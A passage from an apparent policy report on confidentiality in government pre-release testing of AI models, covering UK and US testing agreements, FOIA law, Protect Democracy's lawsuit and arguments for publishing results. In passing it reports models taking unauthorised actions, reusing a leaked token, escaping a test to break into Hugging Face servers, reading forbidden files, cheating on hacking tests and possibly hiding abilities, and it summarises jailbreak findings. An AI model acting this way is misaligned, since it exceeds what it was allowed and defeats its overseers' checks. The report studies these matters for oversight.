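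OpenAI may have been candid partly because UK AISI could publish the same facts. The institute reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak itself, as The Decoder noted, so leaving it out of the card would have looked bad. OpenAI faces no such check on CAISI's findings, because CAISI publishes nothing on American models. OpenAI's openness about UK AISI's results is therefore only weak evidence that it is equally open about CAISI's.

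Two accounts of the same event can also differ in emphasis. UK AISI's report on the July 2026 incident attributes two unauthorised actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added that in one of them the model had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It also pointed out that UK AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, an omission that UK AISI had itself named as a possible cause. Both details are relevant, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's account would probably blame the model less.

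In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside "partner" had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The card's summary doesn't identify the partner, so readers can't tell from it whether a government was involved. The partner was presumably not UK AISI, which did not get the model before release.

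Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 would repeat the behaviour behind the July incident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in real use. The improvement may well be real, but customers had no government result to check it against when the model came out.

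## What confidentiality terms govern the tests?

Nobody outside the governments and the companies appears to have seen a full model-testing agreement. The public announcements describe the access testers get, but not who may publish the results. In both countries, the law protects the secrets a developer hands over more firmly than the findings the testers produce.

A government can keep three different things secret:

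- the results, such as a score or a way round a model's safeguards;
- the test methods, including the questions, the attacks and any secret intelligence behind them;
- the rules of the process, such as which models enter it, who gets access and what happens afterwards.

A good reason to hide a test method is not necessarily a good reason to hide the result or the rules. A school, for example, can publish exam grades while keeping next year's questions secret, and it would normally publish the exam rules too.

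### The American agreements

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. According to MeriTalk, the memoranda gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on the models' abilities and risks and on ways to reduce those risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, said the agreements were not legally binding. If so, neither side could have sued the other for breaking the terms. But a company could still have stopped sharing its models, which is probably the stronger threat in a voluntary programme.

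CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda. NIST wrote of renegotiating "previously announced partnerships" on 5 May 2026, and UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026), citing Politico, also reports that both were renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead describes the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as renegotiated, but those deals were new that day. Neither the old wording nor the new is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the confidentiality terms became stricter.

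According to the May announcement, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement contains nothing about who may publish the results.

The Commerce Department soon removed its page about the three new agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, relaying a Reuters report, says the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's website, which had general information but no details of the agreements. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions, and the three companies did not comment. CAISI continued to operate, so the removal doesn't show that anyone cancelled the agreements.

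The Next Web also reports that several federal officials had publicly worried about foreign spies targeting unreleased models held by the government. That might explain a wish for less attention, but no official has given it as the reason for the removal. The removal hid very little, since news outlets had already reported the announcement and it contained no contract terms.

Nobody outside has seen the clauses that would settle the main questions about publication:

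- whether CAISI can publish a result without the developer's consent, and whether the developer can edit or delay a report;
- what information counts as confidential, and for how long;
- whether a developer may reveal what the government found;
- which other agencies and foreign governments may receive the results;
- whether either side must warn the public about a serious danger.

The joint reports of 2024 show that the original terms allowed publication in at least some cases, though perhaps only with the companies' agreement. CAISI's July 2026 scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest the same about the newer terms. OpenAI summarised CAISI's findings in its card for GPT-5.5, so developers could disclose at least some results too, at least in April. But nobody seems to have objected in any of these cases, so they don't show who decides when CAISI wants to publish and the developer does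 not.

### Are they cooperative research agreements?

US law gives special protection to information from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside party pool resources for research (15 U.S.C. § 3710a). The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services, but it can't give the outside party money.

Under a CRADA, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company. For up to five years, it may also withhold information that the joint research produces, even from FOIA requests, if that information would have been confidential had the company supplied it.

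Suppose CAISI finds under a CRADA that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network. CAISI must keep secret anything the company told it in confidence about how the model was trained. It may also keep its own finding secret if the finding would count as confidential business information, but section 3710a does not require this. A finding from October 2024 would lose this protection by October 2029.

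No public evidence shows that the testing agreements are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). They could fit the definition, because NIST runs federal laboratories, the company contributes a model and the government contributes staff and computers. NIST also used a CRADA for the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that it formed around US AISI. But it called the 2024 testing agreements memoranda of understanding, and a non-binding memorandum is unlikely to be a CRADA, which is normally an enforceable contract.

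The newer agreements are harder to judge, because NIST calls them only "agreements" in its announcement. Testing on classified systems requires detailed rules about access and responsibility, so a formal contract is plausible. Section 3710a is only a possible explanation for CAISI's silence until someone releases their text.

### What would happen to a FOIA request?

If the agreements are not CRADAs, the general law on federal records applies. If someone asked NIST for CAISI's full evaluation of GPT-5.5, the main obstacle would probably be FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", including a company.

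OpenAI's private notes on how it built the model would clearly qualify, but CAISI's scores might not. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that details of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans were not "obtained from" the borrowing banks, because the Federal Reserve had created the information by making the loans. CAISI similarly creates a score by running a test. OpenAI could reply that CAISI obtained the model from OpenAI and that the score reveals something confidential about it. That argument is fairly strong for a version without safeguards, which customers cannot test, and much weaker for a product on general sale.

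The information also has to be confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case about shops' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether such a promise is always necessary. The unseen clauses matter here too, because even a non-binding memorandum might contain the promise.

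If only part of a record is exempt, NIST must release any other part it can reasonably separate. For example, it could black out a description of OpenAI's filters and release the scores beside it. NIST would normally have to notify OpenAI before releasing information the company had marked as confidential. OpenAI could object, and could sue to stop the release if NIST overruled the objection.

FOIA's exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act (section 1905 of title 18) removes much of that freedom for business secrets by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose them without authorisation, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that the act covers at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4. CAISI therefore can't publish information covered by that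 exemption just because it thinks the public should know, unless the company consents.

This gives officials a strong reason to be cautious. An official could in theory go to prison for publishing too much, but withholding too much usually exposes the agency to a lawsuit at worst. A careful employee may therefore prefer to wait for a court order before releasing a score, even if a court would probably issue one.

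Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, regardless of the developer's wishes. It is well suited to test methods that draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. It can also cover a result if disclosing the result would reveal the method or itself damage national security. Because the May 2026 agreements allow classified testing, Exemption 1 may matter more for newer results than for those of 2024. An agency can also refuse to confirm that a record exists if confirming it would reveal an exempt fact, such as the existence of a secret test.

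No court seems to have ruled on a request for one of these testing agreements or for an unpublished test result, so the arguments about Exemption 4 rest on cases about other kinds of information.

### The British terms

Britain has published some memoranda with developers, including one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July 2025. These are broad, non-binding statements about cooperation on subjects such as public services, infrastructure and security, and they do not settle who may publish a test result. UK AISI presumably has more detailed terms for its tests, since companies give it unreleased models, but those terms do not appear to be public.

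UK AISI is part of a government department, so the UK Freedom of Information Act covers it. The department must release the information people request unless an exemption applies.

Section 41 of that act covers information that the department obtained from someone else in confidence, if releasing it would give that person grounds to sue. It would protect a developer's technical secrets. As with Exemption 4 in the United States, it is less clear whether it covers the institute's own findings. It may not cover the whole text of an agreement either. In 2006 a tribunal held that Derry City Council had not "obtained" a contract from the airline Ryanair, because the two sides had agreed it together.

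Section 43 covers trade secrets and any information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. It can cover UK AISI's own findings, because the information does not have to come from the company. A developer could easily lose customers if news of an unrepaired flaw got out. But the department can refuse to release information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

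A British requester could argue that a product is dangerous enough for the public to need the result even if the developer loses business. Exemption 4 has no equivalent balancing test, so an American requester would have to show that the information was not exempt.

Two exemptions cover national security. Section 23 protects information that comes from or relates to the security and intelligence bodies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The department can withhold this information without weighing the public interest. Section 24 covers other information when secrecy is necessary to safeguard national security, but the department must weigh the public interest before withholding it. Because UK AISI works with the security agencies, section 23 could completely block some requests about cyber or weapons tests. The department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds certain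 information, which would let it hide that a test exists.

FedScoop reported in 2024 that the British and American institutes also had their own memorandum on working together. Section 27 of the UK act protects confidential information from another state, so a finding that CAISI shared in confidence might stay secret in Britain even if UK AISI would have published the same finding from its own test.

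No information request appears to have forced the release of a British testing agreement or an unpublished result.

### The framework of August 2026

The most developed legal dispute over secrecy is about the rules for a newer American voluntary framework for early government access, created under Executive Order 14409. The order called for classified measurements of hacking ability, but it did not call for the framework itself to be secret.

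The White House finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. An unnamed White House official told Axios that some things might be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

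That remark is the main evidence that the framework was unclassified. It strongly implies this, but it is a general comment from an anonymous official. The wording of the executive order also suggests that the framework was unclassified.

Some companies learned more than the public did. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on a 4 August White House meeting with leading technology companies, which Semafor described as a preview for a select group. The accounts do not establish whether the companies left with a copy of the full text.

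A later court filing, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), collects details that Axios obtained from people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced". Officials from several parts of the administration would review a model for 30 days. During that time, the company would have to restrict its own employees' access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment that logs every user.

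These leaks describe how a model moves through the process, but not whether the order's nondisclosure requirements extend to the findings.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its coalition partners wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework's text, though they accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. More than two dozen organisations signed the letter, according to Semafor. The next day, CBS News reported that the framework was still not public.

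### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked for the framework on 7 August. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to four offices:

- the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which is part of the White House;
- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP);
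- the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls;
- the Treasury.

The group requested the framework's full text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It also requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a scheme in which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. It asked the agencies to expedite the request, which FOIA allows in urgent cases.

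Only ONCD responded to the substance of the request within ten days, and it said limited resources would delay its reply beyond the usual 20 working days. OSTP asked the group to resend the request by another route, and the other two did not respond in that time.

The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists supporting declarations from several people, including state senator Josh Becker. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that new models were already passing through the review, so the rules could go out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also pointed to pending AI legislation in California and a debate in Congress over the law that protects companies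 when they share information through GOLD EAGLE.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) mainly alleges that the executive branch has created a "secret de facto regulatory regime". According to the complaint, officials shared the framework with selected companies, while Congress, excluded companies and the public could not check how the government made its decisions. It also alleges that the government has named no law that authorises the framework.

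The complaint cites, as one example, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. The complaint argues that people working to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review checks for the same failure.

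The example shows that a company can disclose a serious failure without waiting for the government. It is a weaker argument for releasing the framework, because a seven-page set of rules might not list the tests. Protect Democracy also said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. Its argument concerns the rules, and those thresholds are closer to test methods.

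The first records arrived quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them on 15 September as 132 pages from OSTP, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, learned little from them except that OSTP director Michael Kratsios and chief technology officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions.

That same day the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE offers to AI companies, the identities of the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. The group's lead lawyer had just told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a production schedule very soon.

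### The refusal of 30 October

The agreement did not lead to the framework's release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite reaching the agreement in September. This was not necessarily a breach, because such schedules often require an agency to respond by a certain date, which it can do by claiming exemptions.

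The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), based on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The government had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld every page. It claimed the following exemptions:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
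| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The records stayed secret, but the index shows that more than a month before the government finished the framework, it was telling developers which partners it had cleared for early access. It was still doing so in mid-September.

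The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, although Protect Democracy asked for them. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them. On legal authority, the government cited only the draft executive order, dated nine days before the president signed the final version.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The letter states that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording nearly matches the usual definition of top secret information, which refers to "exceptionally grave" damage. The letter's description seems odd for a document that the White House had apparently previewed to technology companies.

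The official may have spoken imprecisely, the companies may have seen only an unclassified version, or the government may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526, which set the modern classification rules in 2009, allows an agency to classify a record after someone requests the record, but only if the government has not already officially released the information and a senior official oversees the decision for each document.

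Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to withhold. The Justice Department keeps a list of such laws and notes that courts sometimes disagree about whether one qualifies. Here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The act might cover parts of the messages to developers, but it seems unlikely to cover a whole framework that the government wrote.

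Exemption 5 protects certain internal documents. The government claimed it for presidential communications, officials' deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The draft executive order fits this exemption well, especially because it reportedly includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The framework fits less well because the White House had announced it was finished. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a judge in the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had circulated widely.

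The government has a better argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that the developers submitted, and such lists are a standard example of information that Exemption 4 protects. Protect Democracy could answer that the government itself decided which partners to clear, so the public should at least learn how it chose. But even if that argument succeeded, the government might release only the criteria and still withhold the names.

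The government could very likely release some of the framework, because at least some of its seven pages probably repeat or explain the public executive order. The coalition had already conceded that officials might need to withhold parts of the text, and Protect Democracy had said it was not seeking the classified thresholds.

If the dispute goes to a ruling, the judge will consider the decision to withhold afresh, and the agency will have to justify it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained this general rule in an unrelated case. Judges can also read the disputed records in private. In practice they often defer to the government on national security, so the Exemption 1 claim may be hard to defeat despite its oddities. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by early November, and there seems to have been none by early December.

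If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, the framework's text could show whether officials are free to publish what they find under the new process, and whether developers can stop them. Even a complete victory would not release any test results, because the group did not ask for them and did not sue NIST, whose staff hold the unpublished evaluations.

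## How good are the reasons for keeping results private?

Officials, testers and developers give five main reasons for keeping results private. Each justifies withholding something, such as a working attack or the name of an unannounced model, but none justifies complete silence about a model already on sale. Critics suspect two other motives, political control and the testers' dependence on developers. The evidence for political control is stronger, and nearly all of it is American.

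### Results could help attackers

Fear of misuse was reportedly part of the background to CAISI's halt in June 2026. A report could do harm in three ways: it could contain an attack, such as the wording that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen; it could show criminals which model would help them most; or it could take away a government's head start. A column in Semafor made the last point, arguing that early access shows the US government what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

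The first danger is real, but testers can publish a result without publishing the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Mythos Preview's scores and described where the model got stuck, without giving anyone a usable attack. Raconteur reports that the institute recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to misuse 22 unnamed models. That is a success rate of roughly 3%, and the figures don't show how to repeat any of the attempts.

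The second danger, that published results could help malicious readers, is harder to dismiss. A report naming the best model for building a biological weapon would save such a reader some trial and error, which may be why UK AISI pools its biology results. But the US government hasn't acted as if this worried it much on hacking. CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to write a working attack in its tests. That finding is more useful to a criminal than a similar one about an American model would be, because the American developer can strengthen the safeguards and ban the user.

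The head start matters only until foreign governments can test the model themselves, which they can usually do once customers have it. Officials may still want to hide how they use the model, but they can do that without hiding its score.

### Published tests could lose their value

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may recall the answers and score higher without being more capable. A developer could also deliberately train a model for a particular test. The AI Security Institute also noted the opposite concern, that someone might manipulate a model into failing a test to hide a dangerous ability.

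These are good reasons to hide the questions, but publishing a score doesn't reveal the questions. In May 2024 the institute reported that several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute kept the questions private.

Test questions can leak more directly than through publication. When testers send a question to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can record it, whether or not anyone later publishes the score. The AI Security Institute has therefore suggested that developers guarantee not to log its tests.

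### Developers could stop cooperating

Testers have more to lose here, because developers give access voluntarily and sometimes give a lot of it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied the British government with prototypes of its safeguards, models without any guardrails, internal policy guidance, access to its monitoring models and custom tools. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that close collaboration with industry let the two sides share information and reduce risks. Narayan was defending cooperation, not secrecy, but the same argument could easily be used to defend secrecy. A developer that expects bad publicity might send its next model late, send it without the additional access and materials, or not send it at all. The public would then lose the fixes that result from testing as well as the published results, and the fixes probably do more good.

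No developer appears to have publicly ended its cooperation because a government published a result. The best evidence comes from Britain in 2026, where UK AISI issued at least ten posts with results for named models, several of them embarrassing to Anthropic or OpenAI, and still received Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic had withheld the previous version, but reportedly because the White House asked it to, not because of anything the institute had published. In the United States, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI about a week before the halt became public, as Gizmodo noted.

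This evidence is incomplete because outsiders can't see what UK AISI left out to keep the companies happy. The companies that dislike publicity most may also be missing from its posts. Still, developers get free expert testing and some credibility from the arrangement, so they have reasons to stay. The risk of a company leaving justifies giving it advance notice and a chance to correct errors, but not a veto over an accurate report.

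### Results could move markets or expose trade secrets

In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan declined to say, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and did not explain what they were.

Some of the reasons are easy to guess. A test score published before a launch can reveal what a company is about to sell and how good it is. A score for a version without safeguards can reveal abilities that the company has chosen not to offer. A bad result could lower the share price of a listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, or send customers to a rival. That would be unfair if the testers had made a mistake.

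Most of the commercial reasons for secrecy weaken at launch, because competitors can then buy the product and test it themselves. Secrecy can also worsen the risk to financial markets, because an unpublished result that could move a share price is valuable inside information, and officials in several agencies may have it. Governments handle the same problem with unemployment and inflation figures by releasing them to everyone at an announced time.

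A company that loses customers because of an accurate finding has not been treated unfairly. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, pointed out that American government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Semafor likewise observed that there are no secret tests for car safety or secret methods of approving drugs. The comparison is imperfect because engineers have had decades to learn how to read a crash test, much longer than anyone has had with AI models.

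### Readers could misunderstand the results

Semafor compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and argued that the government isn't hiding a good test from the public, because no such test exists yet. A UK AISI research briefing published on 3 July gives more precise evidence of the difficulty of testing, describing how the amount of computing a test allows can change its result (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

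An AI agent works through a task in tokens, which are short pieces of text. It spends them on reasoning, issuing commands and reading the output. Testers normally set a limit, partly because tokens cost money. For the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, staff raised the limit and recorded what happened to the scores:

- About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks fell to a model only after it had used at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.
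- On public software tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.
- No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million.
- The best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours when the limit was 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it was 50 million.

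Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Suppose a tester gives a model 10 million tokens for "The Last Ones". Based on the institute's evidence, the model will fail every time, and an accurate report will record no completed attacks. Readers may conclude that the model can't break into a company network, when the test showed only that it couldn't do so with that many tokens. An attacker who can afford more tokens might succeed. Publishing a report like this can therefore mislead people, as publishing nothing can.

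Low token limits distort trends too, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the previous year, hacking ability rose about 60% faster when staff measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The institute's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time used the lower limit. If the 60% faster growth applied to the whole period covered by that estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

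Extra computing doesn't always raise scores. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. Scores can also overstate a model's skill if it cheats by taking a forbidden shortcut. Later in July, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

Raconteur reported a related complaint from OpenAI and Anthropic, which submitted models to UK AISI but repeatedly objected that its methods and CAISI's were not standardised. The companies benefit from this objection because they can raise it against any bad result, but it has merit, since the two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 and the new Sonnet in opposite orders in 2024. The article also shows how easily a result gets distorted. Raconteur wrote that Sonnet "far outperformed" other models in engineering, but the new Sonnet barely beat the old one on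 UK AISI's software tasks.

Anyone can catch that error because the institutes published the scores. More detail usually prevents misreading, and UK AISI has reached the same conclusion. It recommends reporting how a model's score changes across a range of budgets, and it is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result. When it published its 4.7-month estimate, it warned that results under the token limit understated what models could do. Different methods are also easier to reconcile when outside researchers can see where the results disagree. After the halt, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued to two White House officials that open findings help future researchers, and asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

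It is also odd for a government to consider these measurements too unreliable to publish but reliable enough to act on. Executive Order 14409 directed officials to set a threshold of hacking ability and decide which models exceed it. The officials have experts to help them interpret a score, but so do universities, security companies and the developers' competitors.

### The motives critics suspect

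When UK AISI announced its new name and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in February 2025, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, warned against superficial scrutiny that would give systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf believes safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships.

UK AISI isn't insulated in that sense. It needs the companies' goodwill to get their models early, and the government's memoranda with some of them go well beyond testing. The House of Commons science committee asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and expressed concern that a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister had taken a global lobbying role. This shows that government and industry are close, but not that anyone suppressed a finding. UK AISI's frank reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence against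 that.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on developers. Independent funding would help, but evaluators would still need someone to give them access to the model.

Evidence of political control is more concrete. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI products in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The organisers finished a report but never released it. Several people told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure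 reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed that the report never appeared, noted that it was January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

The exercise was not a pre-deployment test, the sources on motive are anonymous, and NIST declined to comment. But if the account is right, officials suppressed a finished report before anyone in the new administration had asked them to. Some of the 139 attacks may have been too dangerous to describe, but that would be a reason to cut only those passages. A former NIST employee said releasing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the problem predates the current administration.

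The White House's control over CAISI's leadership is another reason for suspicion. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to justify that removal and the halt on reports. His letter also cites reports that the White House ousted the next director, Chris Fall, though it says elsewhere that Fall resigned. Dismissing a director gives the next one a reason to avoid publishing anything unwelcome.

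Khanna also raised the stranger case of CAISI's work on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study how closely these models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", but CAISI had reportedly dropped the subject from its latest evaluations. The usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply, because such results would not help an attacker or expose an American company's secrets. Nor are they obviously inconvenient for the administration. CAISI may have moved its few staff to hacking tests.

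The Associated Press gave no example of the White House altering a CAISI finding, which critics fear could happen. The Pentagon has also stopped releasing public reports on its weapons tests, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This suggests that CAISI's halt may reflect a wider preference for secrecy.

### What could governments publish instead?

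Governments have several options between full publication and silence. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each reason for secrecy still applies to five of these options, assuming the model is already on sale.

| Reason for secrecy | Register of tests | One-line verdict | Delayed report | Redacted report | Private briefing for legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers | No | A little | A little, after repairs | A little | Only if it leaks |
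| Spoils the tests | No | No | Only if it includes questions | No | No |
| Costs the testers access | A little | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat | A little |
| Moves markets or exposes secrets | No | Somewhat | A little | A little | Only if it leaks |
| Misleads readers | Somewhat | Yes | A little | Depends on the cuts | A little |

A register would list each model a government had tested, with the version, the date and the testing body. It is hard to find a good reason not to have one. The existence of an unreleased model may be a trade secret, but only until launch, and developers often announce the government's tests themselves. Parliament currently gets only totals. In April 2026, Narayan told it that UK AISI had tested over 30 models, about the same figure the institute had published in December. Some readers would mistake a listing for approval, so the government would have to state clearly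 in the register that it was not.

A register could also discourage selective publication. UK AISI aims to draft its reports before it receives a model, so the register could record every approved draft. Outsiders could later see which drafts never led to a published report. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason.

A one-line verdict such as "passed" is the easiest result to read, but it is the worst to publish because the testers say they can't certify a model as safe, and a pass on a small token budget may mean very little. A single factual sentence would be better, such as "Testers defeated the safeguards in six hours and haven't confirmed the repair."

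Delaying publication is the right response to an unrepaired flaw. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair it before they publish. Without a deadline, a developer can postpone both the repair and the report indefinitely. But a company may replace an AI model within 90 days, so a government could publish the basic result at launch and add the sensitive parts later.

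Redaction deals with more of the objections than any other measure that informs the public. The joint reports of 2024 are a good model because they gave detailed scores without describing the attacks. A good redacted report today would also give the token budget and state whether the developer had fixed each fault. The main difficulty is choosing who decides what to remove. An official can remove a finding to avoid embarrassment and cite security, and readers cannot check whether that was the real reason.

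Private briefings could cover the results that must stay secret, such as those from tests built on intelligence about real attackers. Legislators could question the testers and decide whether a problem needed a law or more money. After the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). A similar briefing from government testers would let legislators compare the two accounts.

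But briefings don't inform customers, and they work only if the officials are candid. Legislators may never learn of a fault if they rely on people with an interest in hiding it. According to Defense News, Congress made an independent Pentagon office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley armoured vehicle.

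Better technology could reduce how much has to stay secret. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing with other organisations' private data. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous evaluation even when the data, the model or the test must remain confidential. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets a researcher send a program to the organisation that holds the data. The organisation approves and runs the program, and the researcher gets back only the agreed output. A similar system for AI tests could keep the questions from the developer and the model's files from the government, and release only the score.

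That would address much of the worry about spoiled tests and some of the worry about trade secrets. But the agreement is for research, and NIST has not said that CAISI uses such a system to test frontier models. The software also doesn't control who receives the score, so CAISI could run a confidential test and still need the White House's permission to publish the result.

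## When should silence count as good news?

Silence about a model is good news only if the testing body is more likely to publish a serious finding than a clean one. Outsiders rarely know whether this is true, and often don't know whether the body tested the model at all. The US body has published no report on an American model since December 2024, whatever its tests found, so its silence about any one American model is almost worthless as evidence.

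### A seller's silence

Economists have studied how to interpret silence in a simpler setting, where a seller knows a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box of apples. Buyers know that the box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should assume that a box with no label is empty.

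Sellers can foresee this, so all but the worst have a reason to disclose. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates this with films. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50 from critics. Audiences who understand this will expect a hidden film to score about 25. Studios with films between 25 and 50 would then do better to show them to critics, which leaves only films below 25 hidden. Audiences lower their expectation to 12.5, more studios show their films, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst films stay hidden.

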